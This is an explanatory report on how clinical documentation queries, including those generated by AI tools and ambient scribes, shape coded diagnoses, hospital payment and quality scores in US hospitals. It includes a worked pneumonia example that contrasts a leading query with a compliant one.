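# AI-Driven Clinical Documentation Queries as Indirect Write Access to the Medical Record

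## How a diagnosis reaches the claim and the quality score

Clinical documentation integrity (CDI) is the hospital function that reviews patients' charts and asks clinicians to clarify diagnoses so that coders can code them accurately. In the United States, those codes determine much of what a hospital earns for a stay. They also feed the statistics that regulators, insurers and ranking organisations use to compare hospitals. A CDI specialist who finds a gap in a chart sends the clinician a query, which is a question about the documentation of one patient's visit, rather than filling the gap directly. The clinician's answer becomes part of the record. Software now does some of this work by reading the chart, finding the gap and putting the question on the clinician's screen. Software that has no permission to edit the record can therefore still have indirect write access to it, because its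 queries can change what the clinician adds.

### From the bedside to the code

The provider, the clinician legally accountable for establishing the patient's diagnosis, writes an admission note, daily progress notes and a discharge summary. A coder reads these and assigns codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. One code is for the principal diagnosis, the condition found, after study, to be the main reason for the admission. The rest are for secondary diagnoses. A program called a grouper uses these codes to place the stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which sets the payment. The claim carries the same codes into the databases that others use to calculate quality scores.

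The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), set the rules for the coder's step. CMS is the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. Federal law requires hospitals to follow these guidelines, under which the coder assigns a code based on the provider's diagnostic statement, without checking it against clinical criteria: "The provider's statement that the patient has a particular condition is sufficient."

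Coders may not code laboratory values, X-ray findings or other abnormal results unless the provider indicates that they are clinically significant. Even when a result is far outside the normal range and the orders show that it was treated, the coder may not add the disease on that evidence alone. Under the guidelines, it is appropriate for the coder to ask the provider whether to add an abnormal finding if the provider has ordered further tests or prescribed treatment for it.

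This makes medical sense because the same number can mean different things in different patients. *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), the standard issued by AHIMA and ACDIS, the two American professional bodies for health information managers and CDI specialists, includes a sample query about a patient with severe chronic lung disease who uses oxygen at home and whose saturation is normally between 88% and 92%. A reading of 88% is normal for that patient, but in a previously healthy patient with a new infection it may mean that the lungs are failing. Deciding which is the case requires a diagnosis, which coders have no authority to make.

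A coder may take a few details from other staff's notes, such as the body mass index from a dietitian, the stage of a pressure ulcer from a nurse, or a coma score from an ambulance crew. But the provider must still document the related diagnosis, such as obesity or the ulcer itself. To be coded, a secondary diagnosis must also have required evaluation, treatment, a diagnostic procedure, extra nursing care or a longer hospital stay.

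So a provider must name nearly every diagnosis before it can be coded. If an inpatient's discharge documentation calls a condition "probable" or "suspected", the coder codes it as if it were established, though outpatient rules forbid this. If a doctor treats a condition all week but never names it, it isn't coded. Hospitals and insurers separately review whether the chart's evidence supports a diagnosis the provider did name, which is called clinical validation.

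An answered query can satisfy the rule on its own. According to AHIMA and ACDIS, a coder may code from the answer even if the diagnosis appears nowhere else in the chart, as long as the query was compliant, the responsible provider answered and authenticated it, and the answer is part of the permanent record. If the hospital does not keep queries in the record, the provider has to write the answer into a note, or into an addendum if the note is already signed.

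### A pneumonia stay with three words missing

For example, a patient arrives with pneumonia and an oxygen saturation of 88% while breathing room air. The staff give oxygen, watch the patient closely and treat the infection. The notes contain "pneumonia", the saturation and the oxygen order, but not the words "acute respiratory failure".

The running example is a standard one in the field. AHIMA and ACDIS use a nearly identical case to show how a spoken query should work. Their patient also has pneumonia and an oxygen saturation of 88% on room air, with a respiratory rate of 24 to 32, marked breathlessness and visible accessory muscle use. A respiratory therapist has orders to keep the saturation above 90%. The CDI specialist lists these findings and asks the physician to clarify the condition being treated. The physician answers "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" and agrees to document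 it in the record. In the running example, nobody has queried the physician yet, so the only diagnosis available to the coder is pneumonia.

Missing words can affect the payment through the DRG, which the grouper assigns using the principal diagnosis, up to 24 additional diagnoses and up to 25 procedures, according to CMS's *MS-DRG Classifications and Software*. Many conditions have several DRGs, divided into tiers by the most serious secondary diagnosis listed. CMS labels some secondary diagnoses as complications or comorbidities (CCs) and a more serious set as major ones (MCCs). For pneumonia without unusual features, CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*, the version for fiscal year 2027, lists three tiers: DRG 193 with an MCC, DRG 194 with a CC and DRG 195 with neither. Acute respiratory failure has long been an MCC.

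Each DRG has a relative weight, which compares the cost of its stays with that of the average Medicare stay. Medicare multiplies this weight by a national base rate. The figures below are for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026. The weights and lengths of stay come from Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* pricing table, which reproduces the federal values. The base rate is the sum of the operating rate of $6,752.61 and the capital rate of $524.15 in the Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026).

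| Secondary diagnoses on the claim | DRG | Relative weight | Weight × base rate | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CC or MCC | 195 | 0.6285 | $4,573 | 2.7 days |
| At least one CC | 194 | 0.8059 | $5,864 | 3.4 days |
| At least one MCC | 193 | 1.3144 | $9,565 | 4.9 days |

If the patient has no other complication, the three words move the stay from DRG 195 to DRG 193, which more than doubles the weight and raises the payment from about $4,570 to about $9,570. The actual payment varies by hospital because Medicare adjusts the base rate for local wages, adds money for teaching hospitals and for those with many poor patients, and currently deducts 2% at the end. The base rate also changes every year, and CMS recalculates the weights annually, so the gap of about $5,000 is only a guide to the current one. For fiscal year 2027, the final rule of July 2026 raised the combined base rate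 by about 1.5%, to roughly $7,390, based on the components in HFMA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary from the association of hospital finance managers.

The added diagnosis raises the payment by about $3,700 for a patient who already has a CC but no MCC. It adds nothing for a patient who already has an MCC, since one is enough to reach the top tier. The order of the codes also affects payment. In the unusual case where pneumonia and respiratory failure equally meet the definition of the principal diagnosis, the guidelines generally let the coder list either first. If respiratory failure is first, the stay is assigned to DRG 189 instead of a pneumonia DRG. The 2026 weight for DRG 189 was 1.2354, slightly below that of the top pneumonia tier.

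The extra payment is meant to cover the higher cost of treating sicker patients, and the average lengths of stay in the table support that reasoning. If a patient was in respiratory failure and the chart omits the diagnosis, the hospital is underpaid for care it gave. Medicare overpays if the chart records respiratory failure for a patient who was only short of oxygen for an hour. A documented diagnosis puts the same code on the claim whether or not it is accurate, so distinguishing a more complete record from an inflated one requires evidence from outside the claim.

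### The same codes as a measure of sickness

The list is used for risk adjustment as well as for payment by DRG. Risk adjustment corrects payments or outcome scores for how sick the patients are. Because nobody can examine millions of patients afresh, the correction relies on how sick they appear in the record.

Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare in which private insurers cover patients, is the largest example on the payment side. CMS pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member, scaled by a risk score. The score is based on the member's age, sex and other characteristics, and on the diagnoses that providers recorded in the previous year. CMS groups the diagnosis codes into Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCCs), and each category that counts adds a set amount to the score. If no provider documents a chronic illness during a year, it drops out of the following year's score even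 though the patient still has it. This gives insurers, and the medical groups that share their revenue, a reason to prompt clinicians about chronic conditions at office visits. AHIMA and ACDIS apply the same standards to these prompts as to hospital queries.

On the quality side the usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio for deaths:

O/E = observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

The numerator is the number of patients who died. The denominator is the number of deaths expected by a statistical model, which gives each patient a probability of dying, based largely on age and coded diagnoses, and adds up those probabilities. A ratio above 1 means more patients died than the model predicted. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, the model predicts 50 deaths, and 50 patients die. The ratio is 1.0. If better documentation adds a serious secondary diagnosis to 200 of the charts, and each addition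 raises the patient's predicted risk by five percentage points, expected deaths rise from 50 to 60. The ratio falls to 0.83, although the number of actual deaths is still 50.

*Impact of documentation on interpretation of administrative data* (Antonios, 2016), a letter from a hospital internist in Kansas, cites two earlier projects to improve physicians' documentation. Observed mortality did not change, but expected mortality rose, so the median mortality index (the ratio of observed to expected mortality) fell. That result alone doesn't show whether the old charts understated the patients' illness or the new ones overstated it.

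For most diagnoses on the claim, the coder also enters a flag for whether the condition was present on admission. Quality models often credit a hospital only for conditions that were, because otherwise a complication the hospital caused would improve its score. The pneumonia patient's oxygen saturation was already 88% on arrival, so respiratory failure, if the provider documents it, would normally be flagged as present on admission. The diagnosis would then raise both the payment and the expected risk of death.

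### Why hospitals employ people to ask

Clinicians write mainly for other clinicians. A note such as "Pneumonia, 88% on air, on two litres, wean as able" gives the next doctor on shift almost everything that matters. A diagnostic label for the patient's respiratory state would add little for that doctor, but the coder needs one. Sometimes the clinician does use a label, but one that can't be coded. "Urosepsis" is common on hospital wards, but CMS and NCHS treat it as too vague to code, so a coder who sees it must query the provider.

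Hospitals built CDI programmes to close this gap. Antonios describes them as a nationwide response to poor documentation by physicians and says their primary objective was financial, with better public quality figures and research data as further benefits. The letter also reports that training physicians raised the share of stays with a CC or MCC on the claim. The increase may mean that doctors had been leaving out conditions they treated, but it would also occur if the training had taught them to describe mild illness in stronger terms.

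The specialist reads charts, often while the patient is still in hospital, and compares the findings and treatments with the documented diagnoses. The specialist queries treatment that no diagnosis explains, and should also query a diagnosis that seems to lack support, where an honest answer may remove a code. In an AHIMA and ACDIS example that mirrors the running example, a pneumonia patient's notes contain "acute respiratory failure", but the patient has a respiratory rate of 12 and is not using the accessory muscles.

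Data from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, give some sense of how the reviewers choose their charts. In *Measuring case severity*, Xiang, Durance and colleagues (2022) built a severity score from coded diagnoses alone, grading each of 18 body systems by whether it had no code, only minor codes, or at least one CC or MCC. They developed it on 923,266 stays at highly ranked American hospitals. In the test portion, it sorted 85.6% of stays into the same high or low severity group as a widely used commercial grading, which also draws heavily on secondary diagnoses. They then compared Michigan Medicine stays that CDI specialists had reviewed with those the specialists had not. The reviewed patients already scored as much sicker on admission, and their scores rose by discharge, while the other patients' scores hardly changed.

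Xiang and colleagues take that rise as a sign that CDI work helps to capture severity. They may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because the specialists had picked out the sicker patients, who develop more new problems in hospital whether or not anyone reviews their charts. The selection is still informative, since it shows which charts CDI staff chose to spend their limited hours on.

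The coding rules leave the choice of what to ask almost entirely to the hospital. They require a query in a few situations, such as urosepsis, and permit one for an abnormal finding under treatment. Two hospitals with identical patients and equally truthful doctors could still submit different data because one asked about low oxygen saturations and the other asked about something else. If asked, the pneumonia patient's doctor might answer "acute respiratory failure" or say that the patient was never that ill. Without a query, the chart and its DRG 195 assignment will probably stay the same. When software chooses the queries, it can read every chart in the hospital and send a question before the doctor has finished the note.

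## What counts as a query, and how software produces one

A question that appears while the doctor is still writing may not look like a query. Vendors sell such messages as nudges, prompts, alerts or advisories, and some have resisted the idea that the rules for CDI staff apply to them. ACDIS and AHIMA set out a test in their August 2026 update of those rules for deciding whether a message is a query, whatever it is called.

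### A test that ignores the label

Under Section XI of the ACDIS and AHIMA practice brief, a message is a query if it offers a provider a specific diagnosis or wording for the record "for consideration" and concerns a specific patient's visit. The vendor's name for the message and its place on the screen don't matter. The brief exempts passive clinical decision support, which displays reference information without directing the provider towards a particular response for a particular patient. A hospital in doubt should treat the message as a query.

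In the running example, a box beside the pneumonia patient's note that offers "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" meets the test, but a link on every chart to the hospital's criteria for respiratory failure does not. A message that lists the saturation and the oxygen order and asks what condition the oxygen is treating is also a query, even though it names no diagnosis, because the brief's general definition covers any communication that seeks to clarify the documentation of an individual encounter.

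Five years earlier, the same two bodies had classified alerts by purpose in *Compliant clinical documentation integrity technology standards*, which AHIMA announced in December 2021 in *Rapid Technology Advancements Impacting CDI*. Murphy, a former director of ACDIS, explains in *Is a computer-generated nudge a query?* that the paper separates documentation alerts, which must follow the query rules, from clinical or critical alerts, which need not. Its example of a clinical alert is hyponatraemia, or low blood sodium. Bundenthal, Burleson and colleagues made the same distinction for AHIMA in *Prospective Clinical Documentation Integrity (CDI) Reviews and Query/Alert Practice Best Standards* (2021). They define a clinical alert as one that supports a decision about care, such as how to respond to an abnormal result or an allergy, and a documentation alert as one meant to influence what the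 provider writes.

Purpose is harder to establish than content. For example, software can display a sodium level of 131 (slightly low) as a result that needs attention, or it can display "an electrolyte disorder is noted" and ask for the type. MedLearn's *Artificial Intelligence Documentation Prompts Must be Compliant, Too*, an undated opinion piece, rejects the second wording because the software has then made a diagnosis that the provider has not. The piece prefers a prompt that reports an abnormal level and asks whether a clinically significant diagnosis corresponds to it. Under the 2026 test, both questions are queries, but the result displayed alone is not.

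The same column reports that representatives of several companies "all resist the notion" that their real-time alerts are queries. Murphy concedes that the professional guidance is against them, but asks whether new technology calls for new guidance and why software shouldn't simply prompt for hyponatraemia when the sodium level warrants it. He is cautious because insurers deny claims over leading queries (those that steer the clinician towards one answer), the provider carries the liability for a wrong diagnosis, and AI always produces an answer. He suggests that companies wanting to avoid the query process should share that liability.

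The vendors' position is hard to reconcile with their own material. A presentation from 3M (2023) describes nudges that appear in the record as the physician works, so that the physician closes common documentation gaps before saving the note. A message with that aim functions as a query. The 2026 brief explicitly names nudges, so they count as queries under professional standards, although the brief isn't legally binding.

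### Cases near the boundary

A sepsis alarm is the hardest case to classify. It names a diagnosis and a patient, and it is not passive, so a literal reading of the 2026 test would make it a query. Murphy, following the 2021 paper, places it outside the rules because nobody expects a sepsis detector to present a multiple-choice question about a critically ill patient. The two positions can be reconciled if "for consideration" means consideration as an entry in the record. The test would then exclude an alarm that only urges treatment, but would cover the same tool once its next screen offered "sepsis" as text for the note. ACDIS and AHIMA do apply the brief to sepsis coordinators who ask providers to validate the diagnosis.

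Decision support can change the record even when it is exempt from the query rules. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 encounters. Clinicians with help from a language model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis as clinicians without it.

A list of suspected chronic conditions sent to the doctor before an office visit is clearly a query. Bundenthal and colleagues give the example of an alert about a patient whose medication list includes insulin but whose chart has no diagnosis to explain it. The 2026 brief expressly covers prompts about HCCs, the diagnosis groups used to calculate Medicare Advantage risk scores. Many record systems also print the HCC label in brackets beside diagnosis codes in the provider's pick list. The label probably doesn't meet the test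 for a query, because it contains no question about the patient, but it may well influence which code the provider picks. Bundenthal and colleagues worry that it draws attention to codes that affect payment.

A diagnosis in an AI-drafted note appears without a question. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a visit and draft the note for the clinician to sign. If the doctor said "acute respiratory failure" aloud, the draft is a transcription. If the software inferred the phrase, it has presented the clinician with a specific diagnosis to approve for a specific encounter, which meets the test for a query. Goar, in *CDI's Battle Against AI Hallucinations, Context Errors*, describes how a physician, Jay Anders, had a checkup with a doctor who used such a tool and found atherosclerotic heart disease and a diabetic complication in his own notes. Anders has never been diagnosed with heart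 disease, and nothing in his history explains the diabetic entry. ACDIS and AHIMA say automated queries should not fill in the answer field, and a drafted diagnosis comes close to doing that.

General education is not a query. ACDIS and AHIMA exclude discussions of documentation practice and case reviews that don't identify the patient. A lecture on when low oxygen amounts to respiratory failure is education, even if it changes what doctors write the following week. If the speaker then asks one of those doctors about a particular patient with pneumonia, that question is a query.

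### Five kinds of software

ACDIS and AHIMA list four kinds of tool in Section XI, and ambient scribes are a fifth. The tools differ mainly in who sees their output and when.

| Kind of tool | When it works | Who sees the output | When the output is a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time documentation assistance | While the provider writes | Provider | Whenever it raises a diagnosis or asks for detail about this patient |
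| Post-visit coding tools | After the visit or discharge | Coder or CDI specialist | Only once someone puts the gap to the provider |
| Language models that draft queries | Before, during or after the visit | CDI specialist, or the provider directly | On delivery to the provider |
| Record-system advisories | As the provider opens or works in the chart | Provider | If they put a documentation option for this patient, rather than reference information |
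| Ambient scribes | During the visit | Provider, as a draft note | If the draft contains a diagnosis the provider did not state |

Products often combine several of these. Hospitals have adopted some of them widely. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, an analysis of a 2025 survey, reports that 73% of hospitals have adopted ambient documentation and 45% have adopted software that generates or suggests billing codes from the chart. The survey's list of 16 uses does not include documentation queries, so it does not show how many hospitals use software to ask them.

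The makers' sales and support documents show how the products are meant to work, but they are poor evidence of performance. Nuance's *How AI Can Address CDI's Top Challenges* (2022) presents real-time assistance as a replacement for the older process, in which a specialist finds the missing diagnosis, writes a query and sends it. The software scans the whole chart and identifies errors and omissions while the physician is documenting. 3M's rival product, CDI Engage One, evaluates notes continuously as the physician writes them, according to its fact sheet (3M, 2020). Dolbey, a smaller company, aims its software at CDI staff instead. According to its user guide, *CDI/Clinical Alerts*, each alert has a "topic", the diagnosis it targets, and staff use the alerts to decide which charts to open first.

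### From the chart to the signed note

The mechanism is easier to see in AutoDx, a tool that physicians at the University of Chicago built inside Epic, their hospital's record system. *Implementation of a Real-Time Documentation Assistance Tool* (Cerasale, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) describes how AutoDx takes a diagnosis from the data to the note. The tool has since grown from three diagnoses to 15 and spread across the health system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How UChicago Medicine created an Epic application*. AutoDx uses hand-written rules rather than a language model, and the 2024 paper does not list respiratory failure among its conditions. But the designers of a tool that generated a query about the pneumonia patient would have to make the same choices.

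The first decision is what the software reads. AutoDx started with laboratory values, vital signs and the grids in which nurses and dietitians record their findings, and later versions also searched imaging reports for key terms. Software that reads more of the chart finds more gaps but also picks up outdated or misleading facts. Bundenthal and colleagues describe a tool that reviewed a patient's full record and past insurance claims. It suggested a diagnosis of acute stroke, although the stroke had happened the year before and resolved. It also suggested pulmonary hypertension because the patient took sildenafil, which treats that condition but which the doctor had prescribed for erectile dysfunction.

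An ambient scribe often lacks information that the note needs. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, examined the facts missing from AI-drafted notes of 3,000 real primary-care visits. A language model attributed 33% of the missing facts to information that existed only in the record, and 32% to examination findings and vital signs that nobody had spoken aloud. A scribe would miss the pneumonia patient's saturation of 88% unless someone read it out. A tool restricted to the current stay might miss that the patient uses oxygen at home, which would change what the 88% means.

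The next choice is what counts as a gap. AutoDx uses three kinds of rule. A single recorded finding generates a diagnosis of obesity or malnutrition. A diagnosis of low potassium requires both the laboratory value and an order for replacement. For brain swelling or the type of heart failure, the data only suggest a problem, and the provider has to choose from a list. A rule for the running example might require a saturation below 90% on room air, an oxygen order, and no mention of respiratory failure in the notes. Also requiring a fast breathing rate would produce fewer queries and limit them to sicker patients.

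More recent software infers gaps in the chart rather than matching fixed rules. A conference poster from ACDIS (2024) describes a 60-year-old man whose chart contains the words "heart failure". Older language software captures the phrase, while newer software combines it with his breathlessness, a blood test and a heart scan, and infers that the diagnosis needs more detail. *Artificial intelligence-assisted medical coding and DRG management*, a review, describes the same shift from rules to machine learning to language models, and warns that a language model's explanation may not represent reliable clinical reasoning.

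Language models are also bad at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that models performed near chance when judging whether an AI-written note was missing anything. Changing the wording, the criteria or the answer format didn't make them usable. Performance partly recovered when the model first listed the facts established in the conversation and then checked each one against the note. Finding a missing diagnosis requires a further inference, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a tool needs a list of things to look for. Whoever writes the list then decides which omissions the tool can find. If the list consists of diagnoses that raise payment, the tool will report only those gaps.

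After the software finds a gap, it selects clinical indicators, the findings in the chart that support a diagnosis. 3M's 2023 presentation describes software that produces "evidence sheets" of these indicators automatically instead of by hand. For the pneumonia patient, the saturation and the oxygen order suggest respiratory failure, while a normal breathing rate would be evidence against it. A tool that passed on only the findings that triggered its rule would omit the evidence against the diagnosis.

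Nobody can ask about every gap in every chart, so the software has to rank them. Nuance lists "prioritizing cases with greatest impact" among its product's benefits, along with improved reimbursement and quality outcomes. *How AdventHealth is Using AI to Connect Clinical and Rev Cycle Teams* (Gale, 2025) reports that the hospital system AdventHealth also uses AI to decide which charts to review first. "Impact" could mean money, expected deaths, or the danger that the chart will mislead the next doctor. A ranking by payment would put the pneumonia patient near the top, since one answer can move the stay from DRG 195 to DRG 193. A query about a patient whose documented respiratory failure looks doubtful would rank at the bottom, because it could only lower the payment or leave it unchanged.

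Rules on wording don't govern which queries a hospital sends, so it could word every query neutrally and still send only the profitable ones. ACDIS and AHIMA recognise that a system's design may favour reimbursement over clinical accuracy. But the audits they recommend concentrate on leading language, the sourcing of indicators and the answer options, all of which an auditor can see in a single query. To detect bias in the ranking, an auditor would have to compare the queries the hospital sent with the ones it could have sent.

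The next step is to word the query and its answer options. For the pneumonia patient, the options might be acute hypoxic respiratory failure, low oxygen without respiratory failure, and a free-text box. MedLearn's columnist watched a demonstration of a commercial tool that cited a weak heartbeat (an ejection fraction of 25%) and a dose of diuretic, and offered acute systolic heart failure as the only choice, although three other types of heart failure would also have fitted. In AutoDx, the provider picks from a list that the hospital's physicians and CDI team reviewed in advance. A language model can write a new question for each patient, so it is impractical for a committee to approve every version beforehand. ACDIS and AHIMA therefore allow hospitals to audit such queries regularly instead of reviewing each one before delivery.

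The timing of a query affects what the provider knows when answering it. At Memorial Hermann, another hospital system, queries from CDI staff often arrived several days after the doctor had managed the condition, an executive explains in Healthcare IT News' *Cerner AI helps Memorial Hermann document its diagnoses*. The hospital turned to prompts inside the record system that appear as close to real time as possible. A prompt in the pneumonia patient's admission note would reach a doctor who has just seen whether the patient is struggling to breathe. A provider answering a query at discharge would know how the illness turned out but may have to reconstruct the first hour from the chart.

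The recipient matters too. In a 2020 fact sheet, 3M promises to match physicians with nudges on specific conditions "for targeted impact". At the Chicago hospital, ordinary CDI queries went first to the note's main author, often a resident (a doctor still in training). If the resident declined, took too long, or gave an answer that the sender found "unfavorable", the query went to the supervising attending physician. The 2026 brief forbids sending a query to another provider to override the first provider's judgement.

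Designs differ most in how they capture the answer. For AutoDx's more complex conditions, the provider follows a link from a message in the note to the list, then chooses a diagnosis or declines. The system stores the choice as data and blocks the provider from signing the note until every message has an answer. The simpler conditions need no answer. For obesity, or low potassium that the doctor has treated, the diagnosis appears in the note automatically, and a provider who disagrees has to delete it. The hospital's compliance and legal leaders reviewed the process before launch, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 brief's objection to queries that fill in their own answers.

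Other tools let the provider ignore the prompt. MedLearn's columnist points out that the CDI specialist then can't tell whether the doctor considered the diagnosis and rejected it. Suppose the pneumonia patient's doctor is too busy to think about the question. If the text appears by default, the chart records "acute respiratory failure". If the doctor can ignore the prompt, the chart records only "pneumonia". If the tool blocks signing, the chart records whatever the doctor clicked to dismiss the message.

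Finally, after the provider chooses, AutoDx inserts the diagnosis into the note with a brief assessment and plan, in the same narrative as the sentences the doctor typed. At Memorial Hermann, diagnoses that doctors added in response to the older CDI queries rarely appeared in later notes. Once the words "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" are in the pneumonia patient's signed note, a coder can use them like any other statement by the provider.

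### What studies have measured

Cerasale and colleagues judged AutoDx mainly by how many ordinary queries CDI staff still had to send. Among hospital medicine patients, queries on the targeted diagnoses fell from 0.15 to 0.07 per patient between January and March 2020. In the neurological intensive care unit, queries of all kinds fell from 1.55 to 0.65 per admission after the tool's introduction in 2022. The unit had also trained its staff in documentation, and queries on some untargeted subjects fell too, so the tool probably didn't cause the whole decline.

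A later study of a children's version, *Improving Provider Documentation Using a Pediatric Automated Documentation Assistance Tool* (Smith, Boland and colleagues, 2025), is more convincing on that point. It found that targeted queries fell by 58%, from 80.7 to 33.9 per 1,000 discharges, while the query rate for other diagnoses did not change. However, providers did not report spending significantly less time on queries, a result Smith and colleagues call "task substitution".

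AutoDx's own messages are queries under the functional test in the 2026 definition, but both studies used "query" for the messages that CDI staff send. The number of questions that reached clinicians may therefore have stayed the same or risen even though CDI queries fell. That fall also doesn't show that the notes were accurate. Cerasale and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check patients' clinical findings to see which diagnoses belonged in the notes.

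Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, measured the effect of individual questions that a language model wrote. Their system drafts a note or a set of codes from a visit transcript, asks one question of at most 20 words, receives an answer of at most five, and revises the draft. It can repeat this for up to five rounds or stop early. On the 3,000 real visits, five rounds raised the score for diagnosis codes, which accounts for both missed and wrong codes, from 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100. The completeness of the notes rose only from 46.9% to 48.8%, and simple questions achieved nearly all of that gain. Coding benefited from harder questions with several options, which take more effort for the clinician to answer.

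Of 21,309 question-and-answer turns, 9% made the output worse. The most common fault in the questions, found in 39% of the harmful turns, was asking for something the draft or transcript had already settled. In 40% of the harmful turns, the answer added nothing new, but the software rewrote the text anyway and introduced errors. In another 32%, the answer included details that the source did not support, such as the side of the body or the subtype of a disease. Cohen and colleagues recommend leaving the draft unchanged when an answer adds nothing new, and not asking about facts that are already settled.

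No clinician took part in these exchanges. One language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, generated the drafts and questions, simulated the clinician and evaluated the results, and no human checked its evaluations. The simulated clinician had the reference answers, which for coding were descriptions of the codes that the practice had billed. A coding question therefore scored well if it moved the draft closer to the billed codes, whether or not those codes were correct. Because the simulated clinician already had the answers, the experiment could not show how often a question's wording would have steered a real doctor.

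## What makes a query leading

CDI professionals compare a leading query to a lawyer's leading question in court. *Physician Querying . . . Being Successful and Compliant* (Bryant, 2018), a training webinar for coders, gives two examples: "Was the patient on Lasix [a diuretic] to treat CHF [congestive heart failure]?" and "The patient was dehydrated, correct?" Each question contains its expected answer. A query can also steer a provider less openly, through its title, the findings it lists or the answers it offers. The practice brief from ACDIS and AHIMA therefore has rules for each part of a query and for when a hospital may send one.

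The ban on leading queries began as a condition for accepting query forms. Bryant recounts that in January 2001 CMS told the contractors reviewing Medicare claims not to accept the forms. The contractors raised concerns, CMS held a public meeting in July, and in October CMS let them consider forms that presented the facts clearly and did not lead. AHIMA published a practice brief on queries the same year and later versions in 2008, 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022.

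The current edition of ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2026)* started as a draft in April 2026. The comment period closed on 12 June, according to Wilk's *ACDIS/AHIMA Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). Hendren's *Note from the ACDIS Director* (2026) reports that close to 200 individuals and groups responded and that the final text replaces every earlier edition.

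The draft defined a leading query as one that "directs or influences the provider toward a specific diagnosis or procedure" instead of allowing independent judgement. The final brief omits that definition and describes only a nonleading statement, which asks for clarification without pointing to a desired answer. On a strict reading, "influences" would have covered many queries that the draft permitted, since almost any query that names a diagnosis has some influence.

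A query can also be noncompliant without being leading. A neutrally worded question breaks the rules on evidence if it cites findings unrelated to the current stay, regardless of its effect on the provider.

### Rules for the text of a query

A query's title can be leading because the provider sees it before any findings. ACDIS and AHIMA accept "CDI provider query - respiratory status" and reject "Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure", which gives away the expected answer. A title may name a diagnosis already in the chart. For example, Bryant sees no problem with "anaemia" in the title if the notes contain that word and the query asks which type.

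A query may never mention payment, quality measures, insurers' denials or other reporting. These don't affect whether the patient has the condition, and a doctor who knows which answer pays more has a financial reason to choose it. The previous edition, ACDIS/AHIMA's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice (2022 Update)*, applied the same principle to problem lists, the running lists of a patient's diagnoses. Providers were not supposed to see labels such as MCC or HCC when they picked a diagnosis for the list. The 2026 brief does not repeat that rule, so it gives hospitals no direct guidance on the HCC labels that many record systems show beside diagnosis codes.

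The query must include the clinical indicators that justify it, cite where each one is in the chart, and report them without interpretation. If the chart records a heart rate of 120, the query should give that number and not "tachycardia". If haemoglobin is 10, the query should not list "anaemia" as an indicator, because its writer would then be making the diagnosis the query is supposed to ask about. The citations let the provider check each indicator in context.

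ACDIS and AHIMA set no minimum number of clinical indicators for a query, since what is relevant varies from patient to patient. The 2019 edition of their guidance said that how well findings relate to the condition matters more than their number. The query writer may not include or leave out findings in a way that could push the provider towards one answer. Published diagnostic criteria may appear at the end of a query, with their source, as long as nothing marks one answer as preferred.

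A query may not use bold type, arrows, underlining or highlighting, because they show the provider which finding or answer the writer considers important. However, hospitals may decide whether to keep formatting that was already in the chart, such as an abnormal laboratory result in colour. Removing it seems safer, because laboratory systems usually highlight only abnormal results, so the copied colours would draw attention to the evidence for a disease and away from the evidence against it.

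In a multiple-choice query, the indicators must support every diagnosis listed. A query about a low sodium level of 122 can't offer hypernatraemia (high sodium), because an option that no doctor would choose isn't a real choice. The query also needs an open option, such as "Other, please specify", so that the provider can reject every diagnosis on the list.

Yes/no questions are for diagnoses that a provider has already documented. A query can ask whether a documented pneumonia was present on admission, whether a urinary infection was due to a catheter, or whether the provider agrees with a pathologist's finding of cancer. A yes/no question about a new diagnosis is leading because it supplies the answer and the provider only has to agree. If only a dietitian has documented malnutrition, the query has to be multiple choice, with the dietitian's findings as evidence, because dietitians have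 no authority to establish the diagnosis.

### One question, asked two ways

In the running example, the chart contains "pneumonia", a saturation of 88% on room air and an oxygen order. Suppose the triage nurse also recorded a respiratory rate of 18, which is normal, and wrote that the patient was "speaking in full sentences". A leading query about this patient might look like this:

> Title: Query for acute hypoxic respiratory failure
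>
> This patient was severely hypoxic on arrival (**oxygen saturation 88%**) and required oxygen. Respiratory failure is an MCC and would show how sick the patient really was. Did the patient have acute hypoxic respiratory failure?
>
> - Yes
> - No

A compliant query could cover the same gap as follows:

> Title: Respiratory status
>
> - Oxygen saturation 88% on room air; respiratory rate 18; "speaking in full sentences" (nursing triage note, 3 March, 14:10)
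> - Oxygen at 2 litres a minute by nasal cannula (provider order, 3 March, 14:25)
> - Pneumonia (admission note, 3 March)
>
> Please clarify what condition, if any, the oxygen was treating.
>
> - Acute hypoxic respiratory failure
> - Low oxygen without acute respiratory failure
> - Other explanation of the findings (please specify)
> - Unable to determine

The leading query's title contains the diagnosis, while the compliant query's title gives only the subject. "Severely hypoxic" is the writer's interpretation of a number, and "required" is an interpretation of the order, which shows only that the patient received oxygen. The bold type draws the doctor's attention to a particular fact. The sentence about the MCC introduces payment, and its second half suggests that a conscientious doctor would agree. The final sentence is a yes-or-no question about a diagnosis that no provider has documented.

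The leading version also omits the normal breathing rate and the nurse's remark. This fault is the hardest to spot because the saturation and the oxygen order are both real, and a doctor who answers from the query alone cannot tell what is missing. The compliant version includes the evidence on both sides and where to find it. It offers a milder explanation as well as the more serious one, lets the doctor write something else, and uses "if any" in case there was nothing more to diagnose.

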